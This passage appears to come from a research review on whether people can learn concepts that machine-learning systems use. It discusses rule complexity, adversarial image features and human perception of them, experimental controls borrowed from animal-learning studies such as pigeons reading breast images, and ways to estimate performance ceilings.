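With no irrelevant features, c = 0. Examples at the two ends then give an error of 25%, and the error approaches zero as the examples move closer to the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, c averages about 3. Examples at the ends then give an error of 44%, but a pair at the boundary gives 50%, which is no better than guessing. The two boundary examples hardly differ on the relevant feature, so nearly every rule that fits them uses an irrelevant one. In the experiment with lines of different lengths, by contrast, the relevant feature was obvious, and limited memory could explain why clear examples worked better.

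### Named parts, paper and wording

Breaking a rule into named parts should make it easier to learn, but there is little direct evidence for this. Defining "parent" first shortens the great-grandparent rule from eight clauses to three. In the 2018 study, only students who saw meaningless labels and were not asked to name the rule until afterwards scored higher on this rule with the extra term, and the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.09).

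The search formula suggests that naming parts may not be enough. If "win in two" becomes a third basic term in the Island Game, the rule for winning in three shrinks from seven clauses to five. The number of possible rules falls from about 34 billion to (4 × 3³)⁵, or about 15 billion, still far beyond either group's bound. Yet a person could state the whole rule as "force a block, then make two threats at once". If people could learn and use that sentence, the formula would overestimate the difficulty of rules whose parts have familiar names.

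Writing down intermediate steps should make a rule easier to apply, because people don't have to remember them. The definition of C_ex excludes such help, since people have to answer without seeing the explanation again. But the students in the 2018 study could see the rules while answering. About half saw the great-grandparent rule in its eight-clause form, and they must have averaged at least about 5.5 out of 7, even if everyone else had a perfect score. That rule is twice as long as the estimated four-clause limit for students in the Island Game. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the students in the 2018 study had training in the notation and the eight clauses follow a regular pattern. A better test would give Island Game players the rule for winning in three on a card and let them make notes.

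The teacher's wording can also make the same rule easier or harder to learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught 144 people to find a fault in an electric circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. One group learned without explanations, one read explanations written by language models, and one read short explanations written by experts. In the planned analyses, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks.

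Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those given the short explanations did better on circuits than those given none, by about one standard deviation. Those given the language models' longer explanations did no better than those given none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming. Language models acting as judges had preferred the longer explanations, so their ratings did not predict how well people would learn.

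### Concepts without a readable rule

Ai and colleagues define their limits for programs that output rules. A neural network has weights instead of clauses, so researchers would have to find a rule that describes what it does before they could apply the limits. The literal description of AlphaZero's concepts, as weighted sums, is too long for anyone to work out in their head, but a much shorter rule might give the same answers in almost every position.

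The length of a rule also depends on the terms used to state it. The rule that male chicks have a convex bead is short for people because they can see convexity directly, but a program that starts from pixels would need a long definition of it. To apply the limit on search to pictures, researchers would need a list of the features that people can use as basic terms, and no one has a complete list.

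A short description of a concept in terms people already know is good evidence that they can learn it. A long description is much weaker evidence that they can't, because a shorter one may exist, and no general procedure can always find the shortest. In the Island Game study, Ai and colleagues left open how anyone could show that a concept cannot be explained.

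## Image features too faint to see

People can't apply even a short rule about pictures if they can't see the feature it mentions. Image-recognition networks seem to rely partly on such features. The evidence comes from adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a network give a different answer. In one example, a network recognises a photograph of a panda but calls a slightly altered copy a gibbon, while people see a panda in both.

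To make such a copy, a program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's score for "gibbon". It then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the score, and repeats this until the network changes its answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour, and the program keeps every change within a limit, ε. With ε = 2, no value changes by more than 2, which is less than 1% of the range.

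### Learning from the perturbation alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often work by altering real patterns that also help predict what an ordinary photograph shows. Many researchers had regarded the perturbations as a sign of faults in the networks.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change δ:

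useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a feature f averages 0.4 for cats (y = +1) and −0.4 for dogs (y = −1), so that y · f(x) averages 0.4. If an invisible change to the image can move f by at most 0.1, the average stays at 0.3 or more, and the feature is robust. If such a change can move f by 0.6, the average can fall to −0.2. The feature is then useful but not robust, because the change can make a cat score like a dog.

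To test whether such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training photograph until a network assigned it to a different category, then gave it that category's label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", although only the perturbation connected it with cats. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary ones. They chose the new categories at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat, in the other.

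| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no perturbation | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new category | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed new category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed scheme is the more convincing test, even though its scores are lower, because someone who learned from the visible animals would call every dog a cat and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. In the random version, a perturbation may also have made some visible features slightly more typical of the new category. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh suggesting that this could account for a small part of the accuracy.

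*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn to classify ordinary images from training images that look mislabelled, but stresses that some perturbations do not use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted this because Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations from which a new network could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause in its title, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

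Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on images that contained mainly non-robust features, using three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. With the least successful method, non-robust features gave only 31% of the accuracy that ordinary CIFAR-10 images gave, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

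This weakens the claim that the features capture something important about cats and dogs. But it doesn't show that people couldn't learn them, because a teaching experiment supplies labels, as the training in the original study did. And the features are machine concepts whether or not they are "real" in Li's sense, because a trained network determines their values.

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans" because they are brittle. Their definition, however, concerns how a feature responds to small changes and does not mention human sight or learning. Finding out whether people can perceive or learn such features requires experiments with people.

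### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told 1,800 online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures. In most of the eight experiments, they asked participants to guess those answers. Some pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel". Others looked like television static or were photographs with a patch of noise in one corner.

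Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. The figure was 98% in the first experiment and 88% among participants who chose from 48 labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that someone who matched the machine on only two of 48 pictures would count as agreeing with it. By that measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues, who also ran the coloured-patch experiments, calculated the average agreement instead.

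| Pictures | What people chose between | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 pictures for a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
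| Photographs with a noisy corner | machine's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with altered surfaces | machine's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance in every task, but often not by much. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour or shape to rule out implausible labels. One picture, which a network had labelled a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" no longer stood out when the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which the curve could also suggest. Across ten pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were competing labels like these and 49.8% of the time when they were random, compared with 25% expected by chance.

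Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels because they looked plausible, so the low score means that what people saw fitted several labels about equally well, not that they saw nothing relevant. A further experiment is harder to reconcile with Zhou and Firestone's optimism. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like pictures and asked people which of three best matched a category. Agreement was at chance overall and wasn't significantly higher for any single picture.

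All these scores, like the chick novices' 60.5%, come from people who had not yet been taught. Zhou and Firestone found that accuracy on the static pictures rose over the eight trials, and they suggested studying whether training could improve it further. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have done better on later trials partly by eliminating pictures they had already matched.

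Most of the patterns in these experiments were also easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda photograph, where the changes are tiny and cover the whole picture.

### A two-point effect

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested these fainter changes. They first flashed photographs with fairly large perturbations (ε = 32) at 38 people, who chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more errors when the perturbation favoured the wrong category than when the researchers had turned the same perturbation upside down, which removes most of its effect on networks. The 95% interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. But the perturbation might have caused the extra errors simply by covering useful parts of the photograph.

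Three further experiments, with almost 400 people each, removed the time limit and used perturbations from ε = 2 to ε = 16. People saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some trials asked which version was more like a cat and others which was more like a truck, so choosing the more distorted version every time would not have raised the score above 50%.

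Across all perturbation sizes, people chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the experiment. At ε = 2 in the omelette task, they did so 52% of the time. The standardised effect was small (0.18) but unlikely to be luck (p = 0.002). A network not used to make the perturbations made the expected choice 85.3% of the time.

An ordinary teaching experiment would miss an effect of this size. On a 20-item test, someone who is right 52% of the time will average 10.4 correct answers instead of 10. An experimenter would need about 3,900 trials from one person to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

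The result still shows that people can get some information from perturbations of this size, and practice might help them use it. That information may be only part of what the network uses, though. When people compared perturbations from two kinds of network, they preferred those with stronger edges, and people already use edges to recognise objects.

### Failure caused by the display

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people and machines should separate what each knows (competence) from what it does (performance), as studies of babies and animals do. Babies clumsily drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, which shows that they do know something about it. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers does not learn to speak, perhaps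 because its throat can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words but not the grammar, which is better evidence of a real limit than a failure to learn speech would have been.

People may fail to see what a network detects in an adversarial image because the screen doesn't show it. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary display. If a network receives a pixel value of 142.0 for one image and 142.3 for another, a screen with 256 whole-number levels will show 142 for both. A person comparing the images on that screen sees two identical pictures, and even an ideal observer could only guess which is which.

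No lesson can teach a feature from a display that omits it or in which the eye can't detect it at all. The teaching power is then zero, so a failure doesn't change the probability that people could learn the concept from a visible version.

### Too faint or too spread out

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two reasons people do not recognise non-robust features. Their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp fine patterns that span an entire image. These problems need different remedies, as a simplified example shows.

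Suppose photographs of cats and dogs differ in a fixed pattern of 10,000 pixels, some on average one level lighter in cats than in dogs and the rest one level darker. Each pixel varies independently from photograph to photograph, with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Judging by one pixel would give the right answer about 51% of the time. A network can combine all 10,000 by adding the pixels that tend to be lighter in cats and subtracting those that tend to be darker. The average totals for cats and dogs then differ by 10,000 levels, and the standard deviation of each total is 20 × √10,000 = 2,000, which allows 99.4% accuracy.

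Making the contrast 20 times stronger would turn a difference of one level into 20, but it would also raise the standard deviation from 20 levels to 400. Judgments based on a single pixel would still be right only 51% of the time. Stronger contrast helps when a difference is too small for the eye to detect, but not when other variation hides it. In that case, a person or a program has to add up the values of many pixels.

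Dujmović and colleagues doubt that the limits of human eyesight are the main reason people and networks disagree. The same program produced some pictures that people could match to labels and others that they couldn't, and there is no reason to think that only the second kind depended on invisible details. Networks also make mistakes after changes to an object's colour or position that people can easily see. These are good arguments about the pictures in question, but they don't settle the matter for a perturbation of two levels.

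### The amplification test and its catch

Researchers could test whether faintness is the obstacle by making the feature easier to perceive, for example by increasing its contrast, giving it its own colour or turning it into sound. Before the lesson, they would show people three copies of a photograph, one of them perturbed, and ask which is different. This requires no knowledge of the categories, so a score at chance (33%) would suggest that people can't see the feature. If people can pick out the different copy once the feature is amplified, it is no longer too faint for them to perceive.

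One group would then learn from the amplified images and another from the originals, with the same labels and the same amount of practice. If only the amplified group passed a transfer test, faintness would be the likely reason the other group failed. If both groups failed, people might still need more examples or a better lesson, since they can fail to learn even features they see clearly, as they did with the coloured patches.

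However, a redrawn feature may be a different concept. In the invented example of a program that sorted animal calls by a tone at 30 kilohertz, playing the recordings at a tenth of their speed would lower the tone to 3 kilohertz. People could then hear it, but they would still have to pick it out from the other sounds. If a lamp instead lit up whenever the program detected the tone, people would score perfectly but would have learned only to watch the lamp.

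The display turns the image x into a picture D(x), and the learner finds a rule g for which g(D(x)) matches the machine's answer f(x). The more of f that D computes, the simpler g can be. In the example with 10,000 pixels, a computer could do the addition and show the total as a grey square. Anyone could learn that a light square means "cat", but the computer would already have classified the photograph.

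A study by Elsayed and colleagues, described by Firestone, shows how a feature can change when researchers make it visible. The team designed perturbations to fool networks even after the images had passed through a model of the human retina. The perturbations that made networks classify cats as dogs then contained shapes that looked doglike to people too. When people saw the pictures briefly, some answered "dog", although Dujmović and colleagues note that accuracy fell by less than 10%. The study shows that people and networks can respond to the same perturbation, but not that people can learn the original faint patterns, because the retina model had led the program to produce different ones.

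Researchers can reduce this problem by redrawing every image in the same way, without using the network's answer. The redrawing should also be reversible, like slowing down a recording, so that it neither adds nor removes information. As a further check, they can gradually weaken the amplification during practice and finish with the original images. People who then did clearly better than 52% would have learned something they could find in the original images. Similar training with exaggerated sounds helped Japanese listeners tell r from l.

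None of the human studies described above trained people on adversarial features and then tested them on new images, with or without amplification. Li and colleagues produced pictures that could be a starting point for such a study. They generated non-robust features from random noise instead of adding them to photographs, so no photographed object hid the pattern. The results still looked like noise to people, but spectrograms also looked meaningless to most people. Nobody has reported showing volunteers a few hundred of the noise-based pictures with the network's labels.

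## Controls that separate the explanations

Psychologists had to interpret animals' failures to learn long before anyone tried to teach people a network's concepts. If a rat learns a task and a fish doesn't, the fish may be unable to learn it, or it may be less hungry, care less for the food or see the signal badly. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, saw no way to rule out these other explanations by giving both animals equal conditions. Nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how many worms mean as much to a fish as a food pellet does to a rat.

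He proposed varying the conditions instead. If a species fails at every level of hunger that researchers try, hunger probably isn't the reason. In one of his examples, rats that received food on only half of their training trials usually keep responding longer after the food stops than rats that received it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite whether they were moderately or very hungry. Researchers could then vary the reward, the signal and the effort of responding in the same way.

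Control by systematic variation requires many tests because the conditions can affect one another and so must be tested in combination. Six conditions at three settings each would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Bitterman accepted that researchers could test only a sample of the combinations and might miss the one that matters.

### A list of conditions without an end

Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argued that researchers had never varied the conditions enough to show a difference in intelligence between any two non-human vertebrates. Species are known to differ in eyesight and motivation, but the experiments are supposed to establish whether they also differ in intelligence. He also noted that species had repeatedly mastered tasks that earlier researchers thought they could not learn. In one study, pigeons did much worse than rats in a maze with food at the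 ends of its arms. Another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

Success sometimes depends on a condition that few people would have listed. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a task in which a pigeon sees a sample picture and has to choose which of two others matches it. Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all before choosing could not match new pictures, but pigeons that had to peck it 10 or 20 times could. In a later study by Colombo's team, pigeons trained with two pictures failed even with 20 pecks, but others trained with three pictures succeeded. Two pictures allow only four arrangements of sample and choices, which a bird can memorise, while three allow 12.

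Such cases invite the objection that somebody can always blame a failure on an untried condition, so no experiment could ever show that an animal is unable to learn something. Macphail had asked how anyone could rule out every condition without a complete list of them. He nevertheless concluded that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. Delius, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, compared this conclusion with the argument that cigarettes are harmless because nobody has proved that they do harm.

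Bitterman replied to the objection by arguing that absence is a matter of degree. A failure becomes more convincing as the range of conditions widens, provided that the other species succeeds across a similarly wide range. Rats switched from a large reward to a small one usually slow down, often below the speed of rats that have only ever had the small one, but goldfish do not. In a commentary printed with Macphail's article, Bitterman listed failures to find this effect in goldfish with pellets, worms and liquid food, and with several kinds of response. Macphail countered that rats do not always show it either. The two disagreed about how much variation is enough, a question that more experiments can narrow.

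Some conditions also matter more than others. Colombo and Scarf think few people would blame a species' failure on the size of the pictures, but an apparatus that stops an animal from taking in a picture properly is a serious possible cause. Researchers who teach people can also limit their claim. If they claim only that people can't learn a concept with a stated display, amount of practice and set of aids, they don't have to try every other display.

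Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, suggests keeping the apparatus, the reward and the response the same and changing only what the animal has to work out. Thomas gave rats 300 problems, each with five trials, in which they had to choose the odd object. They stayed at chance on the first trial of each new problem but did better on the second. They could evidently tell the objects apart and wanted the food, since they learned within one trial which object was rewarded, but they had not learned to choose whichever object was odd.

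This method rules out poor eyesight and low motivation, but not poor teaching. The pigeons that pecked the sample only once could also see the pictures and wanted the food, but they failed because of the training procedure. Thomas adds that a journal rejected the rat study for reasons other than its methods, and that the editor and a reviewer had mentioned its negative results. If failures stay unpublished, nobody can tell how widely researchers have varied the conditions.

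### Pigeons and breast images

*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) describes three tasks, and the pigeons' success on two of them helps to explain their failure on the third. The pigeons looked at a medical image on a touchscreen and pecked a blue or a yellow button, and a correct choice earned food. They learned to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images, and to decide whether part of a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) contained microcalcifications, small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer. They failed at the third task, in which every mammogram showed a mass and they had to tell benign masses from malignant ones.

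Four birds took each test, which mixed new images with familiar ones. On new images the birds got food whatever they chose, so they could not learn the answers during the test. Guessing would score 50%.

| Images | Training | Familiar images, day 1 | New images, day 1 | New images, days 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, in colour | 20 days per magnification | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Calcifications | 40 days | 83% | 69% | 72% |
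| Masses | 80 days | 71% | 50% | 44% |

The birds had learned something general about tissue and calcifications, but they seem only to have memorised the masses. Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, and the third task required them to remember 120 (20 masses in six orientations). Even so, they learned slowly, and one bird never did reliably better than guessing.

Both mammogram tasks used 20 training images and 20 test images, with the same screen, buttons and food. The birds' success with calcifications therefore makes it unlikely that they failed with masses because they were not hungry, could not work the buttons or could not see anything useful in a mammogram of that size. Less practice can't be the reason either, because at 120 trials a day the birds had about 9,600 trials with masses and 4,800 with calcifications.

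The cause probably lies in the masses themselves. The differences may be too faint at that resolution, or ten examples of each kind may be too few for such a varied category. Pigeons may also be unable to learn the distinction at all. The calcification task can't distinguish between these explanations because it was easier. Birds had to detect small spots rather than judge the form of something present in every image. Training new birds on 200 masses instead of 20 would test whether the number of examples was the problem.

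The failure was also measured less precisely than the table suggests. The birds averaged about 45% on new masses over five days, but there were only 40 different images. If the birds always judge an image the same way, the result is compatible with a true score of about 60%, but not 72%.

One of the article's successes also needs correcting. Levenson and colleagues added up four birds' votes on each tissue image and described the result as 99% accuracy. The figure is an AUC of 0.99. The birds had already trained on all the images, so it doesn't measure how well they would judge new ones.

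### Sight, practice and order

A set of controls, one for each explanation, can separate the explanations for people as the three tasks did for pigeons. The easiest to run is a discrimination test, like the one suggested for faint image features. Volunteers see two items side by side that either differ only in the feature or are identical, and answer "same" or "different". If they can tell the items apart, they can see the feature, but they may still fail to find it among other details or to remember it from one item to the next, as may have happened with the lines close to the boundary.

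Researchers can check whether people had too little practice by prolonging the lesson and testing them at intervals. The tests have to use new items, because the pigeons' scores on familiar masses rose for weeks while they learned nothing they could apply to others. If scores on new items are still rising at the end, the lesson was too short, and if they are flat, a little more of the same practice is unlikely to help. But scores can also be flat because people hold a wrong belief that the examples never contradict, or because they are still looking for a rule. Once they find the rule, they can go from guessing to near-perfect scores within a few trials.

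To test whether order matters, researchers show another group the same examples, equally often, in a different order. Twenty examples can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so researchers have to pick a few that theory predicts will matter, such as starting with the clearest cases or introducing exceptions gradually. If people learn the concept from one of these orders, it is learnable and the original order caused the failure. If they fail with all of them, order is probably not the cause, but the choice of examples may still be.

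### Another lesson on the same concept

A second teaching set tests the teacher's assumptions about the learner. If the teacher chose the original examples for someone who eliminates rules one by one, the new set should suit someone who compares each item with remembered examples. The first learners' accounts of the rule can guide the choice of new examples. If people fail with both sets, a single mistaken model of the learner is less likely to be the cause. Both sets may still depend on the same assumption, such as that people will look at the whole picture.

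One control is to tell people the rule, so that they don't have to discover it. If they then succeed, they can apply the concept, and they failed earlier because they hadn't found it. If they still fail, they may be unable to see the feature, remember the rule or carry it out quickly enough. This control requires a complete statement of the rule, which people in the patch experiments did not get.

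Researchers may have the wrong rule for what a neural network has learned. Before teaching the rule, they should have a computer apply it to several hundred items and count how often its answers match the network's. If they match only 60% of the time, people who follow the rule perfectly will also score 60%.

### Evidence that the procedure can teach

The positive control, a concept known to be learnable, should be taught with the same instructions, number of examples, pay and time as the main concept. If people learn it, the failure on the main concept is not due to careless volunteers, confusing instructions or faulty software. Any difference between the two concepts could still explain the failure, so they should be as similar in difficulty as possible. Researchers can't match them by how well people learn them, since that is what the study tests, but they can match them by discrimination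 scores, rule length and the number of features that vary.

An easy positive control proves little. In the patch experiments, for example, people succeeded with overall colour, but this did not show that the procedure could teach a rule about one segment among five.

The control must also work reliably. Bitterman mentions an effect of extra training that appears in fewer than half of experiments with rats. Two failures to find it in fish therefore meant little, since two experiments with rats might well have failed too.

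An untrained group takes the same tests as the learners but gets no lesson or, better, an equally long lesson on something else. Its scores show how much people improve just by taking the test twice, so this control mainly protects against false successes. It can also expose a harmful lesson. If learners score 50% and untrained people score 58%, the lesson has taught people something wrong, whereas the 50% alone would suggest they had learned nothing. The comparison doesn't show which part of the lesson made the difference.

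### Passing for the wrong reason

Learners can pass a transfer test from memory if its items only look new. When Levenson and colleagues first rotated the tissue images, the birds got 77% of the new views right. Those were still pictures of familiar tissue, so the score was not evidence that the birds had learned the category. Colombo and Scarf describe pigeons that trained on red and green and then did well on yellow and blue. Pigeons see yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the colours the experimenters considered new were hardly new to the birds.

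Learners can also pass a proper transfer test by using a feature that only correlates with the right one. The malignant tissue images tended to be darker than the benign ones, and their overall hue could also differ. Levenson and colleagues therefore gave four other pigeons images in a single purple hue, with brightness and contrast evened out by hand. These birds still did better than chance on new images, but significantly worse than the birds that saw colour. They could partly succeed using shape and texture, and colour or brightness probably accounted for part of the original score.

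If researchers can't equalise a suspect feature, they can test people on items where it points to the wrong answer. Mistakes on individual items can also help identify the feature a learner is using. The pigeons often classified one benign image as malignant. It contained densely packed cells, as many of the cancers did, which suggests that the birds were judging the tissue's texture.

Trying more lessons also raises the chance that one will appear to work by luck. If a team tries eight lessons, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work when it does not, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The team should repeat the successful lesson with new volunteers and new items before claiming that people can learn the concept.

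### One invented experiment

Suppose a network sorts photographs of moth wings into types A and B. Researchers have found that calling a wing type A when its veins are closer together at the tip gives the network's answer for 94% of wings. To find out whether people can learn this rule from examples, they show 50 volunteers 30 labelled wings, then test them on 40 new ones. The volunteers average 52%, and 50 other people who had no lesson average 50%. With groups of this size, two averages can easily differ by 3 points by chance, so the lesson had no measurable effect.

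The discrimination test shows people three copies of a wing, one with its veins moved closer together. They pick the altered copy 45% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. When the pictures are three times as large, they pick it 92% of the time. The original display was therefore poor, but a new group taught with the larger pictures still averages only 54%.

The positive control is a rule about the curve of the wing's edge. In the large pictures, people notice a change in the curve 91% of the time, so the two features are about equally easy to see. Another group reaches 79% on the edge rule after a lesson of the same length, so the volunteers, instructions and amount of practice are good enough for teaching at least one rule of this kind.

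The researchers return to the veins and show people the 30 wings ten times instead of once. People now get 96% of those wings right but only 53% of new ones, because they have memorised the 30. Another group sees the clearest examples first and averages 55%.

Next, the researchers ask people what they think the rule is, and many answer that type A is darker. This is not true in general, but colour happened to match the label for 21 of the 30 wings in this lesson. An irrelevant feature with two equally common values matches the label at least this well in about 2% of such lessons, so if the wings have 50 such features, at least one will probably mislead people in this way. The researchers then choose 30 other wings, with equal numbers of dark and pale ones in each type, and the average rises to 68%. A group that is told the rule reaches 83%.

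People's answers for individual wings confirm the diagnosis. Colour suggested the right type for half of the test wings and the wrong type for the other half. After the first lesson with large pictures, people got 64% right when colour suggested the right type and 44% right when it suggested the wrong one. After the lesson with balanced colours, they got 69% and 67% right.

Finally, the researchers try the balanced examples with the original small pictures.

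| | Original examples | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small pictures | 52% | 54% |
| Large pictures | 54% | 68% |

The lesson had two faults, one in the size of the pictures and one in the choice of examples, and correcting only one barely helped. If the researchers had gone back to the original lesson before each change, they could have concluded that neither fault mattered. Keeping each correction in place while testing the next is safer.

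If people had stayed at 54% after being told the rule, with large pictures and a successful positive control, the researchers would have had good reason to doubt that people can apply the rule by eye in this display. They could then have tested whether people can apply it with a ruler.

### Controls in the eight cases

The table counts a control if at least one study of the case ran it with people. "Part" marks an incomplete version.

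| Case | Side-by-side test | Long practice | New order | Second teaching set | Rule stated | Positive control | Untrained group | New test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chick sexing | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Spectrograms | no | yes | no | no | part | yes | no | yes |
| Retinal photographs | no | no | no | part | part | no | no | unclear |
| AlphaZero's concepts | not needed | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
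| Coloured patches | part | part | no | yes | part | yes | no | yes |
| Examples for the wrong learner | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Machine-learned rules | not needed | no | yes | part | yes | part | no | yes |
| Faint image features | part | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Several entries are partial because the control did not match what the researchers wanted to know. The rules in the retinal lessons may not be ones the network uses. In the Island Game, the positive control for the rule for winning in three moves was the much shorter rule for winning in two. People who compared faint image features side by side had to choose the picture that looked more like a cat, which is harder than noticing that two pictures differ.

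## Ceiling estimates and the weight of a null result

In the invented moth experiment, people averaged 68% after the lesson with large pictures and balanced examples. Guessing would score 50%, and the rule matches the network's answer for 94% of wings, so they gained 18 of a possible 44 points. If the type had depended on details too small for the pictures to show, 68% might have been the best score anyone could reach. Researchers therefore need an estimate of the ceiling to interpret a low score. They can calculate what an ideal observer would score, test a machine that has only what the learners had, or look for the people who do the task best.

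### What the display allows

An ideal observer, such as the one for the coloured patches, sets a ceiling that no person can be expected to beat. The calculation uses d′ ("d prime"), which measures how far apart two categories are. It is the difference between their averages divided by the noise, meaning the standard deviation within each category.

Suppose each picture shows one of two kinds of cloth and contains 100 patches. A patch is on average 3 levels brighter in cloth A than in cloth B, and its brightness varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 10 levels. One patch therefore has a d′ of 3/10, or 0.3. Adding up 100 independent patches makes the difference 100 times as large but the noise only 10 times as large, so the whole picture has a d′ of 3. If the two kinds are equally common, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that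 lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. For this cloth, the best possible accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%.

The same formula turns a person's accuracy, P, into a d′, and efficiency compares the person with the ideal observer:

d′ = 2Φ⁻¹(P)

efficiency = (d′ of the person / d′ of the ideal observer)²

Someone who labels 69% of the pictures correctly has a d′ of 0.99 and an efficiency of (0.99/3)², or 11%. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* interprets efficiency as the fraction of the relevant information that an observer uses. In the cloth example, a person who judged perfectly but looked at only 11 of the 100 patches would also score 69%. The formula assumes that people don't favour either answer. If they choose between two pictures side by side, the 2 in the formula becomes √2.

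An efficiency of 11% is not unusually low. According to *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics*, people reach up to about 50% on judgments of this general kind. Efficiency also depends on how hard the task is. When a faint pattern becomes stronger, people's d′ grows faster than the ideal observer's. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* calculates that someone who detected visual patterns with 100% efficiency at a d′ of 3 would be only 24% efficient at a d′ of 1. Researchers should therefore compare efficiencies at similar levels of performance.

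To calculate an ideal observer's score, researchers have to know exactly how the examples vary. They know this for pictures they designed themselves, such as the coloured patches, but not for photographs of retinas. Where they can calculate it, a score near chance shows that the display is at fault.

### A machine under the learners' conditions

For natural images, researchers can train a machine under the conditions the learners faced. They can shrink the images to the size people saw, train it on the same few examples or give it only features that people can name. Suppose a network scores 97% on full-sized photographs, 90% on shrunken ones and 71% on shrunken ones when trained on only 30 examples. People who score 68% after 30 examples are doing about as well as the network trained on 30, and more examples would probably help both.

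Such a score shows what at least one learner can achieve, but other learners may do better. Studies of AI-written text provide two cases in which a machine restricted to named features would have set the ceiling too low. In the first, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who were good at detecting such text to list their clues. They compiled the clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In its best set-up, GPT-4o detected 78% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human-written ones. By majority vote, the five people detected 99% and wrongly flagged none.

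Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. In 1,999 comparisons, judges who had to pick the human-written piece chose the warned writer's 54% of the time. The two groups' pieces did not differ on any feature Tabach measured, such as sentence structure or pronoun use, so a machine restricted to those features would presumably have scored at chance, slightly worse than the judges. But with about ten writers in each group, the study could reliably detect only feature differences of well over one standard deviation, and a few distinctive writers could have produced the judges' preference.

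Machine ceilings also go out of date as models improve. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 language models the same 860 documents and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o was 55% accurate, and Claude Fable 5.2, a model from 2026, was 94% accurate. A person who scored 70% on these documents would be well above a ceiling set with GPT-4o but far below one set with Claude Fable 5.2.

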